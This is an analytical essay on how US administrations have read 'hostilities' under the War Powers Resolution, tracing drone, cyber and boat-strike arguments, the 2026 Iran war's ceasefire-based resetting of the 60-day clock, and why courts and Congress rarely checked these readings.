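After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Iran-backed militias attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria, and the United States struck back. From October 2023 to January 2024, the Biden administration sent Congress a series of 48-hour reports. Just Security describes these as an attempt to treat the fighting as separate incidents, so that the clock stopped and restarted each time. In January 2024, American and British forces also began striking the Houthis, who were attacking ships in the Red Sea. Biden reported those strikes separately too, and they continued at intervals through the year.

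A drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan on January 28, 2024, so Biden could hardly have argued that the troops were safe. Exchanges of fire are also central to the 1975 definition. The argument for separate clocks was that each American strike answered a particular attack and then ended, and that the president did not choose when the militias would attack again. Reagan had treated the clashes in the Persian Gulf in much the same way.

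The argument works for an isolated exchange. In October 2016 the Houthis fired missiles at American warships, the United States destroyed several of their radar sites, and the attacks stopped. Just Security accepted in 2018 that this was a short emergency response, but added that a renewed risk would strengthen the case for starting the clock. By early 2024 both sides were expecting the next attack, a situation that is hard to distinguish from imminent hostilities even under the 1975 definition.

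Officials can use the risk-to-troops argument to say there are no hostilities when the enemy cannot shoot back. If the enemy does have that ability, they can still split the fighting into separate exchanges and say that each one is over.

### When someone or something else takes the risk

In Vietnam, sending Americans to fight usually meant putting them in danger, so danger to troops was a reasonable sign that the country was at war. The connection is weaker when a drone replaces the pilot, when a missile or a computer program works from far away, or when an ally's crews fly the missions, although the people under attack are no safer. An approval trigger based on danger to one's own side can stop working as weapons improve, even if nobody amends the law or openly defies it. It also gives a president who does not want a vote a reason to choose weapons that keep troops out of danger.

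Goldsmith and Waxman argue in *The Legal Legacy of Light-Footprint Warfare* (2016) that Obama's lawyers left a loophole for extended air or cyber attacks that put few Americans at risk. They also report that, by the end of 2015, the US had carried out roughly ten times as many drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under Obama as under Bush.

Jensen (2014), in *Future War and the War Powers Resolution*, finds the same weakness in a second phrase, "United States Armed Forces". He imagines a president who sends 100 armed drones to crush an uprising against an ally. The pilots sit in Nevada, and the drones take off from a neighboring country. Jensen expects the executive to say that no armed forces have entered the ally's territory and that there are no hostilities under the four factors used for Libya. He expects the same answer for autonomous sentry weapons that guard an ally's buildings,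 even if they kill many people.

Jensen's main real-world example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed almost 1,000 centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program and that press reports attribute to the United States and Israel. A bombing raid with the same effect would have raised the question of whether the War Powers Resolution applied. Jensen writes that neither Bush nor Obama notified Congress of any "cyber hostilities". The lack of notice is weaker evidence than he suggests, because presidents report covert operations to Congress under a separate law. The Pentagon's position is stronger evidence. In a 2011 report to Congress, which Jensen quotes, the Pentagon stated that cyber operations might not introduce armed forces personnel into the area of hostilities, though they could be part of a larger operation that did.

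Congress passed a law that same year making offensive cyber operations "subject to" the War Powers Resolution. As Jensen points out, this means only that the executive must follow the Resolution when it applies, and the executive decides when that is. His prediction that presidents will stop reporting remote operations altogether is less convincing, since Obama reported the bombing in both Libya and Iraq within 48 hours. For air strikes, at least, presidents have avoided the Resolution's 60-day limit much more easily than its reporting requirement.

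### Should cheap operations need a vote?

Perhaps the limit should not cover operations that take few American lives and relatively little money, such as drone campaigns, since the usual reason for giving Congress a say is that war takes both. Goldsmith and Waxman reject this view but give evidence for it. Neither Congress nor the public opposed Obama's use of drones against terrorists. Political pressure can also restrain a president without a legal deadline, as in 2013, when the public did not support bombing Syria and Obama backed down.

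A commission of former officials, led by two former secretaries of state, also wanted to exclude small operations. According to Jensen, it proposed replacing the Resolution with a duty to consult Congress about "significant armed conflict", which included any combat operation lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. That duty would have covered a long drone campaign if lawyers accepted it as a "combat operation by U.S. armed forces".

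Goldsmith and Waxman reply that excusing limited operations probably "has matters backwards". Such attacks still kill people and can have serious consequences abroad, and a president can order many of them because each one attracts so little attention. The secrecy and distance that make a vote seem unnecessary also prevent the public debate that might expose a mistake. This is a good argument about a campaign lasting months or years, but a weaker one about a single strike. For terrorist groups, they suggest that Congress set criteria, require the president to report publicly on each new group, and let the authorization expire unless renewed. They do not ask for a vote on every operation.

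### A 90-day blackout under three readings

Suppose the American military uses an AI system to shut down another country's power grid. The system finds its own way into the control networks, switches off substations, and breaks in again whenever engineers restore the power. Most of the country has no power for 90 days. No American leaves the United States, and Congress has not authorized the attack. If the attack counts as hostilities from the start, the law requires it to end by day 62, four weeks sooner.

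Under the House committee's 1973 reading, the clock would probably start on the first day, because that reading requires only a clear danger of armed conflict, and a government whose hospitals and water pumps have lost power may well retaliate. But if the target is too weak to respond, or does not know who is responsible, a lawyer could still argue that no armed conflict is likely and that switching off substations is not fighting.

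The attack involves no exchange of fire, so it does not count as hostilities under the 1975 letter. It could still count as *imminent* hostilities if it created a serious risk of hostile fire against American forces, which depends on the target's weapons. The same blackout might start the 60-day clock if the target had missiles within range of an American base, but not if it had none. Congress would therefore be less likely to get a vote when the target could not strike American forces.

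The 2011 reading is harder to apply. No Americans are exposed, and the administration could say the mission is limited to electricity and the means to code. The risk of escalation is the obvious problem. Jensen thinks anonymity greatly reduces that risk in cyber operations, since it took almost two years to trace Stuxnet, but a government would search much harder for the cause of a national blackout. An honest lawyer might also doubt that cutting off a whole country's power is a limited means, or that a mission is limited when officials cannot predict which network the AI will enter next. Koh might well have called this hostilities. A later administration could still use his factors to conclude that it was not, and the length of the blackout would not weaken that conclusion.

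The administration could also avoid the word. It could argue, as the Pentagon suggested in 2011, that the operation had not introduced any personnel. If military hackers had planted the code years earlier, it could adapt an argument described by FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, that forces in an area before the fighting began were never "introduced" into it. Or it could treat each new break-in as a separate operation.

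Suppose the target works out who is responsible and, on day 20, fires a missile that kills American sailors. If the two sides keep exchanging fire, the fighting clearly meets the 1975 test, and the 2011 argument becomes much weaker. The clock would start that day, even though the United States had been attacking for almost three weeks. The deadline would fall on day 82, so the law would limit only the last eight days of the blackout.

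### What a better trigger would catch

Ma's test, which counts lethal force that American troops use as well as force they face, would also include missions in which the United States only supports a partner. It might not cover the blackout, because lawyers could dispute whether the code itself was "lethal force" even though people would die when hospitals lost power.

Jensen's amendment would cover the blackout more easily. It would extend the Resolution to the armed forces' "supplies or capabilities" as well as their personnel, and to violations of another nation's sovereignty as well as hostilities. But secretly entering a foreign network to spy arguably violates sovereignty too, so Congress would either receive reports on a great deal of routine espionage or have to exempt it. If Congress exempted espionage, officials could argue that a disputed operation was only spying.

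Geoffrey Corn, a law professor whose proposal Jensen discusses, would require notice to Congress when the military issues mission-specific rules of engagement that permit force beyond self-defense. Commanders normally receive such rules when a president orders an attack. The executive writes the rules, so it could try to broaden "self-defense" to avoid issuing them. But the notice requirement would no longer depend on whether the enemy could hit back, and in the blackout it could apply before the first substation lost power.

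## 2025 and 2026: Boat strikes, Venezuela and the Iran war

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the second Trump administration used both of the executive branch's main arguments about "hostilities". It argued that drone strikes on boats were not hostilities because they did not endanger Americans, and later that a ceasefire had ended the hostilities with Iran. In between, it captured Venezuela's president in what it called a law enforcement operation.

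### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, American forces began killing people on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the Pacific. Trump reported the first strike to Congress on September 4, so the 60-day period ended on November 3. By November 2, the United States had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*. The death toll passed 100 before the end of the year, and the strikes were continuing in May 2026.

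Shortly before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. An unnamed senior official explained to the Washington Post that, even at its broadest, the War Powers Resolution applied to "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Most of the strikes came from drones launched from naval vessels too far away for the boats' crews to hurt any American.

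Koh's 2011 argument about Libya relied on four factors, including a supporting role in an allied mission with a UN mandate. The argument about the boats, as the official described it, relies only on the safety of American troops. The State and Defense Departments' 1975 letter gives it some support, because nobody on the boats was exchanging fire with American units. But presidents had often reported strikes as hostilities even when American forces launched them from a safe distance. Just Security lists Clinton's missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama's on Houthi radar sites in 2016, and Trump's own on Syria in 2017 and 2018.

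The administration's theory also makes the September 4 report hard to explain. Apart from hostilities, the law requires a report only when troops enter a foreign country or reinforce a force already there, and neither ground fitted a strike on a boat in international waters. Just Security concludes that the administration must have considered the first strike hostilities, although in November the administration said that the same kind of strike was not. A defender could answer that presidents often report "consistent with" the Resolution without conceding that it applies. That may be so, but the weapons and targets were the same in both months, and the new reading appeared just as the 60 days ran out.

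The administration also claimed that the United States had suffered an "armed attack" and was in a "non-international armed conflict" with the smugglers. It needed that claim to defend killing suspects whom the police would otherwise have to arrest. Koh had also distinguished "armed conflict" from "hostilities" in 2011, but claiming the first while denying the second is stranger here than it was for Libya, which had an army and air defenses. The smugglers would have to be dangerous enough for the United States to be at war with them, yet unable to threaten the forces attacking them.

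Politicians' views on the question have tended to depend on who is president. In 2011 the Republican senators Rand Paul, Mike Lee, Ron Johnson and John Cornyn wrote to Obama that the Libya operation counted as hostilities and had to end within 60 days. Kristi Noem, who was then in the House and was in Trump's cabinet in 2025, voted to order Obama to stop it. In the fall of 2025 a joint resolution to block further boat strikes failed in the Senate.

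### Venezuela as law enforcement

On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The administration described the raid, Operation Absolute Resolve, as military support for a law enforcement operation. OLC had approved it in an opinion dated December 23, 2025. OLC applied the test it had used for Libya and concluded that the raid would not be a "war" in the constitutional sense.

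The 60-day clock was never likely to matter for a raid that lasted a few hours. Classifying the raid as "law enforcement" beforehand mattered more. That label describes the raid's purpose, but the operation included bombing a capital city, which an arrest normally doesn't involve. If an indictment is enough to make an attack count as law enforcement, a president whose prosecutors have charged a foreign leader has a ready justification for using force.

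When senators tried to limit further action in Venezuela, Republicans objected that their joint resolution was not entitled to the War Powers Resolution's fast procedure because American forces were no longer in "hostilities" there. *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (DeCamp, 2026) also recalls that vote, in which Vice President JD Vance broke a tie to defeat the resolution. Two months earlier, Just Security had warned that a narrow definition could be used this way, since the procedures that let a minority force a vote depend on the same word as the clock. A narrow reading can therefore prevent Congress from voting, as well as let an operation continue without a vote.

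### Iran: the first 60 days

The war with Iran was much larger. It began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Just Security calls it the most significant American military action without congressional authorization since the Korean War. By early May, 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran had died, so nobody could plausibly have said that the war put no Americans at risk.

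Trump's first report reached Congress on March 2. It described "precision strikes" and said it was "consistent with" the Resolution, without specifying the ground. Anderson (2026) calculates in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that the 60-day deadline, counted from that date, was May 1. Trump does not appear to have used the 30-day extension for withdrawing troops.

On April 7 Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. Six days later the Navy began a blockade of Iran. At a Senate hearing shortly before the 60-day deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the administration understood that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". A letter to Trump released by Senator Kaine's office quotes the remark and objects that the blockade was itself a form of hostilities.

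On May 1, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that there had been no exchange of fire with Iran since April 7 and that the "hostilities that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated." By declaring the hostilities over, he openly conceded that they had begun, which presidents of both parties have generally avoided doing, as Bridgeman points out in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*.

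"Pausing" the 60-day clock and "terminating" hostilities lead to different deadlines. Thirty-six days had passed between the March report and the ceasefire. If the ceasefire only paused the clock, 24 days were left when fighting resumed on July 7, and they would have run out on July 31. If the ceasefire terminated hostilities, the new fighting would get a full 60 days. On the day of the letter, Everett (2026), in *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push*, reported that the administration planned to reset the clock if the conflict resumed.

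### What continued after the ceasefire

The letter's claim about exchanges of fire was doubtful when Trump made it. On April 19 an American destroyer had fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine, and Marines had come down from helicopters to seize the ship. The claim might still be literally true, because the published accounts don't describe the crew firing back, but whether hostilities have ended can't sensibly depend on whether a ship returns fire.

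The claim became much harder to maintain three days after the letter. On May 4 the United States launched Project Freedom, an operation with about 15,000 service members to help commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz. American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on May 5 that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times. He described the fighting as "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations", a threshold that does not appear in the War Powers Resolution.

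The best rebuttal, which does not depend on any of these incidents, is that the clock also applies to imminent hostilities. The executive defined these in its 1975 letter as a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. In his letter of May 1, Trump wrote that the threat from Iran to the United States and its forces "remains significant". As Anderson argues, it is hard to see how that risk had gone away, since Trump was regularly threatening to resume the war and American ships were enforcing a blockade within reach of Iran's missiles. On this argument, the administration's position fails even under the narrow definition it prefers, whether or not the House committee's broader one should control.

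Critics rely heavily on the blockade itself. In the *Prize Cases*, about Lincoln's blockade of southern ports, the Supreme Court treated a blockade as conclusive evidence of a state of war, and OLC wrote during the Cuban missile crisis that "a blockade is a belligerent act". These precedents are strong but not quite decisive evidence, because the Resolution's term is "hostilities" rather than "act of war". Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who took part in the Brookings discussion, expected the administration to argue that a blockade rests mainly on the threat of force. He did not find this convincing, and it would be an odd argument to make about a blockade that had already involved disabling a ship by gunfire.

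The administration presented Project Freedom as a new and defensive mission. Hegseth called it "separate and distinct" from Operation Epic Fury, the February campaign. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there would be no shooting "unless we're shot at first". These descriptions match OLC's 1980 view that troops who defend themselves while on a lawful mission have not been "introduced" into hostilities. Reagan had made much the same argument for escorting oil tankers in the same waters against the same opponent.

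But earlier administrations that treated clashes as separate had at least reported them separately. Anderson points out that Trump's had sent no new report, at least publicly, by early May on the blockade, the seizure of the ship or Project Freedom. The administration wanted these to count as new operations for the purposes of the deadline. If they were new, the law probably required a report, either under the War Powers Resolution or under the 2023 law that also covers defensive attacks. If they were part of the operation reported on March 2, the original deadline still applied.

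Its officials also described the conflict differently for different purposes. In late April the State Department's legal adviser published a memorandum that said the conflict with Iran had been "ongoing" for years, and at least since June 2025. *The War Clock Never Stopped*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, notes that the memorandum quoted the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which hostilities end when the opposing sides decide to end them "and actually do so". It is difficult to see how a few weeks of blockade and intermittent fire could have ended the conflict if months of relative calm before February 2026 had not.

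As in Reagan's Gulf conflict, describing the conflict as long supported the claim of self-defense under international law, while describing it as short helped with the 60-day clock. Trump undercut the distinction on the day of the letter when he told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war". He also said he had been advised to call it a "military operation" to avoid legal problems. On June 3 government watchdogs announced a legally required review of the war. *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026) describes this as an acknowledgment that the conflict had lasted more than 60 days.

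The administration's position has some merit. The heavy bombing did stop on April 7, well before the deadline, and a law with a time limit has to allow for wars that end. Anderson thinks the Resolution influenced this conduct. He describes "conspicuous compliance", in which presidents stretch the law's words but also pace their operations to make the stretched reading look plausible. We can't easily tell how much the deadline contributed, since Trump also had diplomatic and economic reasons to want a ceasefire. But the fighting later resumed, and according to POGO, both countries carried out strikes throughout May and in the first half of June.

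### The June votes

The deadline did change some votes. On April 16 a House resolution to end the war failed 213 to 214. On April 30 a Senate version failed 47 to 50, but Susan Collins of Maine voted for such a resolution for the first time, explaining that the use of force would be unlawful after 60 days. On May 19 the Senate voted 50 to 47 to bring another joint resolution out of committee.

Some Republicans wanted to authorize the war with conditions instead. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska drafted a resolution that would have allowed some use of force but required measures of success and criteria for ending it. Senate leaders refused to give it the fast procedure, because the War Powers Resolution reserves that for authorizations introduced at least 30 days before the clock runs out. Anderson notes that if the blockade and the mission in the strait really were separate operations, as the administration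 itself suggested, there might still have been time to introduce such an authorization.

The House passed its concurrent resolution on June 3, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. Speaker Mike Johnson had defended the Republicans who opposed it, saying that limits would weaken Trump in peace negotiations. He also said that "Operation Epic Fury" was over (Iran Herald, *Trump faces jolt as US House passes resolution*, reprinted from CNN). On June 16 the Senate failed, 47 to 48, to advance a joint resolution (DeCamp 2026, *Senate Fails To Advance Iran War Powers Resolution*). A week later the Senate adopted the House's concurrent resolution, 50 to 48.

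Attendance may have decided all three Senate votes from May 19 to June 23, because the margin in each was no larger than the number of senators who did not vote. The results are therefore weaker evidence of shifting opinion than they seem.

Reuters called the June vote the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces. Just Security describes it more exactly as the first successful use of the concurrent-resolution mechanism. Both chambers had passed joint resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed them and Congress failed to override him. Trump could not veto the June resolution because it was a concurrent resolution, so it was complete once the Senate had voted. Because of *INS v. Chadha*, it was probably not binding, and in practice it did not stop the war.

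### A new report and a new clock

On June 17, six days before the Senate vote, Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran. It declared an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations on all fronts", but only as an interim step toward a peace agreement. The next strikes came nine days after the signing, according to POGO.

Trump said Iran attacked commercial ships on July 6 and 7. American forces struck Iran on July 7. Trump's letter to Congress, dated July 10, called the strikes "defensive" and "limited" but said American forces were ready to take further action "as necessary and appropriate". That same day he declared on social media that the ceasefire was "OVER", according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). On July 13 he announced that the blockade was back in force.

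The letter was the third report on Iran in a month, but the only one that lawmakers and reporters treated as the start of a new war. O'Brien, Shane and Satter wrote in *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran* (2026) that it gave the administration "another 60-day clock". Democrats immediately rejected the idea of a new clock, which Jewish Insider's *Democrats denounce Trump’s return to Iran war* (2026) describes as implicit in the notification.

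Murkowski stated the objection most clearly, at a Senate hearing on Trump's request for $87.6 billion in extra funding. She said the administration's claim let a president use a temporary ceasefire to "extinguish the war powers clock just at the moment that it becomes legally ...". IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026) reports that Hegseth answered by citing the president's constitutional powers, without defending the count of days.

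She then asked whether the administration would treat the extra money as authorization for the war, as OLC had done in its opinion on Kosovo. Hegseth said he would have to consult the Pentagon's lawyers. Congress had refused to authorize the war, but if it paid for missiles and fuel already used, OLC could later treat the payment as consent. Anderson had recommended in May that Congress expressly state in any spending law that it was not authorizing hostilities.

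According to a Washington Post report that POGO cites, the Pentagon also used the new label, "overseas operations", instead of Operation Epic Fury to record the deaths of four service members since July 7. It put more than 200 wounded troops in the same category, which could affect their care and benefits. The change may have had administrative reasons, but it fits the claim that the February war had ended.

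On July 23 the House voted a second time to direct an end to hostilities. The Senate narrowly rejected a similar measure that month.

### Two counts of the same war

The table counts the days since the March 2 report. In the last column, the count stops at the ceasefire and starts again with the July 10 report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Continuous count | Administration's count |
|---|---|---|---|
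| March 2 | First report | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| April 7 | Ceasefire | Day 36 | Day 36, then stopped |
| April 13 | Blockade begins | Day 42 | None running |
| May 1 | Letter says hostilities have "terminated" | Day 60 | None running |
| June 23 | Senate adopts the House's removal order | Day 113 | None running |
| July 10 | Report of renewed strikes | Day 130 | Day 0 |
| July 23 | House votes again to end the war | Day 143 | Day 13 |
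| September 8 | Second 60 days end | Day 190 | Day 60 |
| September 24 | Senate rejects a resolution, 49 to 50 | Day 206 | Day 76 |
| November 19 | Senate rejects a resolution, 48 to 51 | Day 262 | Day 132 |

The second deadline may have been a day earlier, because a report on the July 7 strikes was due on July 9. The last two figures in the administration's column also hold only if the administration did not treat a later lull as another end to hostilities.

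The administration's count allows 36 days of war in the spring and 60 in the summer, for a total of 96 days of acknowledged hostilities without a vote. It excludes three months of blockade and intermittent strikes. The theory doesn't limit how many times the count can restart, so a president could in principle fight for 59 days, declare a ceasefire, wait for the other side to break it, and begin again.

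An honest version of the theory would need a test for when a pause in the fighting counts as its end. The Pentagon manual's test, that both sides decide to stop and do stop, would be reasonable. The June memorandum comes closest to meeting it, because both governments signed it and it declared a permanent end to operations, but the strikes resumed within about ten days. The May letter relied on the April 7 ceasefire, which had always been temporary.

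### The claim that the limit is unconstitutional

On May 1, the day of the letter, Trump also made an argument that did not depend on how the days were counted. He called it "totally unconstitutional" to require him to seek authorization after 60 days. As Just Security points out, the letter did not repeat this claim. It argued only that the hostilities were over, which would have been unnecessary if Trump had been confident that the limit was void.

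The idea goes back to Nixon's veto message, and it is reasonable to ask how a statute can end a constitutional power on a fixed date. But OLC had accepted the limit in 1980 and again, for most circumstances, in 1993, and Koh told the Senate in 2011 that the administration was not challenging the Resolution's constitutionality. These positions leave some room for a true emergency. Anderson suggests that the administration could have argued more narrowly that Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons was so grave a threat that Congress could not limit the president's response. He adds that this would have required Trump to publicly embrace a very broad view of presidential power, which many voters dislike, including some in his own party.

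Hegseth moved toward the constitutional argument in July. He told Murkowski that "standalone Article 2 authorities" allowed the operation, meaning the president's own powers under the Constitution. If he meant only that Trump could order the first strikes without Congress, the question about the clock remained open. If he meant that Trump could continue the operation indefinitely, the definition of "hostilities" and the letters of May and July no longer mattered.

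### After the second deadline

The second 60 days ended in early September. The administration appears not to have published anything like the May letter to explain why it could continue. Hegseth's July answer would still apply, since it does not depend on how many days have passed.

On September 16, the House responded by voting for a third time to end the Iran war, according to Euronews' *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026). CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reported that the Senate came within one vote of doing the same on September 24, when Thom Tillis of North Carolina became the fourth Republican to support ending the war. One Democrat was absent. Her yes vote would have produced a tie, which Vance could have broken against the resolution.

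The Senate voted again on November 19, after the Republicans lost the midterm elections. The measure failed 48 to 51, a worse result for the war's opponents than the previous vote. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) lists Collins, Murkowski and Paul as the only Republicans in favor, so Tillis had returned to voting with his party. One Democrat, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, voted against the measure, as he had in September.

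The concurrent resolution that failed in November had already passed the House, and it made an exception for forces needed to defend the United States. An exception like this is sensible, because few members would vote to stop troops from responding to an attack. But Trump had described the July strikes as "defensive" too. Even if the Senate had adopted the resolution and a court had been willing to enforce it, the administration could have argued that the exception covered the strikes it wanted to continue.

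## Why courts, Congress and government lawyers let the readings stand

For the most part, judges have not ruled against an administration's reading of "hostilities", Congress has not put its own definition into law, and government lawyers have reused arguments from earlier crises, though each could have done otherwise. Judges have pointed to Congress's power to stop a war, and executive lawyers have treated Congress's failure to use that power as a form of consent.

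### Members of Congress in court

Members of Congress sued presidents over war powers eight times between 1973 and the Libya operation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Litigation Initiated by Members of Congress*. No court decided whether a president had broken the War Powers Resolution.

The fullest explanation is in the D.C. Circuit's *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), a suit by 31 House members over the bombing of Yugoslavia. The government's lawyers argued that the court should not decide the case, and did not argue that the bombing complied with the Resolution. They said that the case was moot (no longer a live dispute) because the bombing had ended, that the members lacked standing (the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue), and that the dispute raised a "political question", which belongs to the elected branches.

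The court dismissed the case for lack of standing. Judge Laurence Silberman's majority opinion relied on *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court had refused to hear legislators' challenge to a law that let the president veto single items of spending. Those legislators could still try to repeal the law. Silberman wrote that the members suing Clinton likewise had "ample legislative power" to stop the war, because Congress could have forbidden the air campaign, cut off its money or impeached him.

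Silberman's reasoning leaves out the 60-day clock. Judge Raymond Randolph, who agreed with the dismissal but not with Silberman's reasons, pointed to the clock's "automatic operation", which leaves the president with "nothing to veto". Under Silberman's approach, members would have to rely on the ordinary lawmaking that the clock was meant to replace.

The Supreme Court struck down the item veto a year after *Raines*, in a case brought by New York City and others whom particular vetoes had harmed. A war rarely produces such a plaintiff, and the three judges in *Campbell* disagreed about what should happen if one appeared. Silberman wrote separately that nobody could bring such a case, however clear the facts, because judges had no workable standard for "hostilities". He thought the 1973 House committee's explanation of the term "hardly helps", since soldiers facing any armed force that is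 not an ally might reasonably expect to come under fire. Tatel answered that a court could decide whether Clinton had exceeded his authority if someone with standing sued.

Tatel has the better argument about Kosovo, since judges often apply vague words to clear cases, and eleven weeks of bombing was a clear case. But Silberman's opinion shows another problem with leaving "hostilities" undefined. The missing definition gave a judge a reason not to review the meaning that presidents had supplied.

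Ten House members sued over Libya in 2011. Judge Reggie Walton dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Obama*, because they too lacked standing and, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *War Powers Suit Dismissed*, had ample legislative means to oppose the operation. Point of Order's *Judge Walton Dismisses Kucinich v. Obama* quotes his complaint about "the relitigation of settled questions of law". Earlier cases had settled that individual legislators could not sue, but not whether months of missile strikes were hostilities.

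### A soldier's case

In 2016 Captain Smith, an Army intelligence officer deployed to Kuwait, sued over the campaign against the Islamic State. He argued that neither the 2001 AUMF nor the 2002 Iraq authorization covered the group, and that supporting an illegal war forced him to violate his oath to defend the Constitution.

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed *Smith v. Obama* that November on two grounds. One was that Smith lacked standing, because any violation was Obama's and a soldier who followed orders had not broken his oath. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Smith v. Obama*, she distinguished him from soldiers who had won standing during the Vietnam War because he did not claim that he had been deployed against his will or that he risked serious injury.

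She also held that the case raised a political question. According to Courthouse News, she wrote that it required inquiry into "sensitive military matters about which the court lacks the resources and expertise". A critic at Just Security accepted her ruling on standing but thought this one was wrong. It does seem weaker, because Smith was asking what two statutes meant, and judges routinely interpret statutes. However, the answer also depended on facts about the Islamic State's ties to al Qaeda.

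The government had argued that Congress ratified the campaign against the Islamic State by paying for it, much as the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had argued about Kosovo. An annotated copy of its motion, *Smith v Obama Govt Motion to Dismiss*, highlights the $5.6 billion that Congress provided for the fight in December 2014. On appeal, a Trump administration lawyer went further, arguing that courts could not review wars even if Congress plainly had not authorized them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judges toss Trump war powers case, citing passage of time*.

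In July 2018, almost nine months after the hearing, the D.C. Circuit held that Smith's case had become moot and vacated Kollar-Kotelly's order without ruling on that claim. The delay matters because most uses of force end sooner than a lawsuit does. For example, the same court decided *Campbell* eight months after the bombing of Yugoslavia stopped.

### Suits over Iran and the boat strikes

The Iran war has lasted long enough that a court could rule on it while it continues. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that the advocacy group NIAC Action sued on behalf of Iranian Americans on September 24, 2026. The group asked a federal court in Washington to declare that the war violated the Constitution's Declare War Clause. A judge could decide that claim without resolving the dispute about "hostilities", but the group still has to show standing. The court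 appears to have issued no ruling by early December.

The crew of an Ecuadorian fishing boat has a more concrete injury. The Maritime Executive's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue U.S. Government Over Drone Strike on Their Vessel* (2026) reports that they are suing over an airstrike that hurt at least two people. A court could decide their suit without ruling on whether the boat strikes were "hostilities".

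Congress itself might be a better plaintiff than its individual members. In July 2026, two House Democrats introduced a resolution that would make the House sue Trump (Office of Rep. John Larson, *Larson, Meeks File Resolution to Enforce War Powers Resolution in Court*, 2026). The draft text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) treats the March 2 report on Iran as a hostilities report under section 4(a)(1), although Trump had not specified the ground. The suit would try to enforce both the 60-day limit and the June removal order.

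Such a suit would be stronger than *Campbell* in some respects. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, notes that several courts have suggested they might decide a war powers dispute if the branches had reached a "constitutional impasse". A resolution passed by both chambers is good evidence of one. In the Brookings discussion, Bridgeman added that a judge would not have to define "hostilities", because Trump had conceded that they began on February 28. Ramsey (2018) sees broader grounds for courts to hear such cases in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*, a 2012 passport case in which the Supreme Court reversed a ruling that a foreign affairs dispute was a political question.

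The executive can also avoid actions that would give someone standing to sue. Finucane said at Brookings that the blockade of Iran could lead to a case like the Civil War *Prize Cases* if the United States seized ships and went to court to keep them, or held detainees where American courts had jurisdiction. As of late May, the government had avoided both.

### Why 34 senators are enough

The judges told members of Congress to use their legislative power, but since *Chadha* a binding order to stop a war has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If every member votes, a president can keep fighting after a veto with the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives. Protect Democracy's *The Bipartisan and Bicameral Congressional Push to Rebalance National Security Powers* counts nine attempts by Congress in 2019 and 2020 to overrule presidential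 actions on arms sales, war powers and national emergencies, and Trump vetoed all of them.

Even a measure with majority support may not get a vote. The Speaker can usually keep it off the House floor, and most Senate business needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The War Powers Resolution's fast procedures were meant to avoid these obstacles, but Anderson describes how they have failed. Before 2026 the House passed three concurrent resolutions ordering withdrawals, on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and none got out of committee in the Senate. Two apparently stalled because they used a verb other than "remove", the word in section 5(c).

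Many members of Congress would rather not vote on a war at all. On Kosovo, the House rejected a declaration of war by 427 to 2 and a withdrawal by 290 to 139, tied on authorizing the air strikes, and then voted to fund the campaign. A member who opposed both the declaration and the withdrawal but voted for the money could claim to have supported the troops if the war went well, and to have refused to approve it if it went badly. A single vote for or against the war would have been much harder to defend if the war had turned out the other way.

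Members of Congress can also have better reasons for refusing to authorize an operation. A member who supports a small operation might worry that a future president will stretch the authorization, as presidents stretched the 2001 AUMF. Refusing seems cautious, but it leaves the president acting on claimed constitutional powers with even fewer written limits.

Congress has some influence even without the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. The coalition that failed to override Trump's veto on Yemen later put limits on certain activities into annual defense laws. Anderson explains that Trump accepted them because he needed the money and powers in the same bills. Such bargaining works better for a long operation than for one that may be over before the next defense bill.

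### How one crisis supplies the law for the next

Executive lawyers have to advise presidents quickly and have few court rulings to guide them, so they rely on what earlier presidents did and what earlier lawyers wrote. They call this "historical gloss", a phrase from Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in *Youngstown* (1952), the case in which the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel industry. Under this approach, a long practice that Congress knows about and does not contest can help show what the Constitution allows.

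When a president uses force, government lawyers explain why it was lawful. If Congress fails to pass a law against it, lawyers for later administrations can cite the operation, the explanation and Congress's inaction. OLC's 1980 opinion on defensive force, for example, came out of the Iran hostage crisis. Finucane recalled at Brookings that the Biden administration invoked the opinion's approach more than 40 years later for the campaign against the Houthis.

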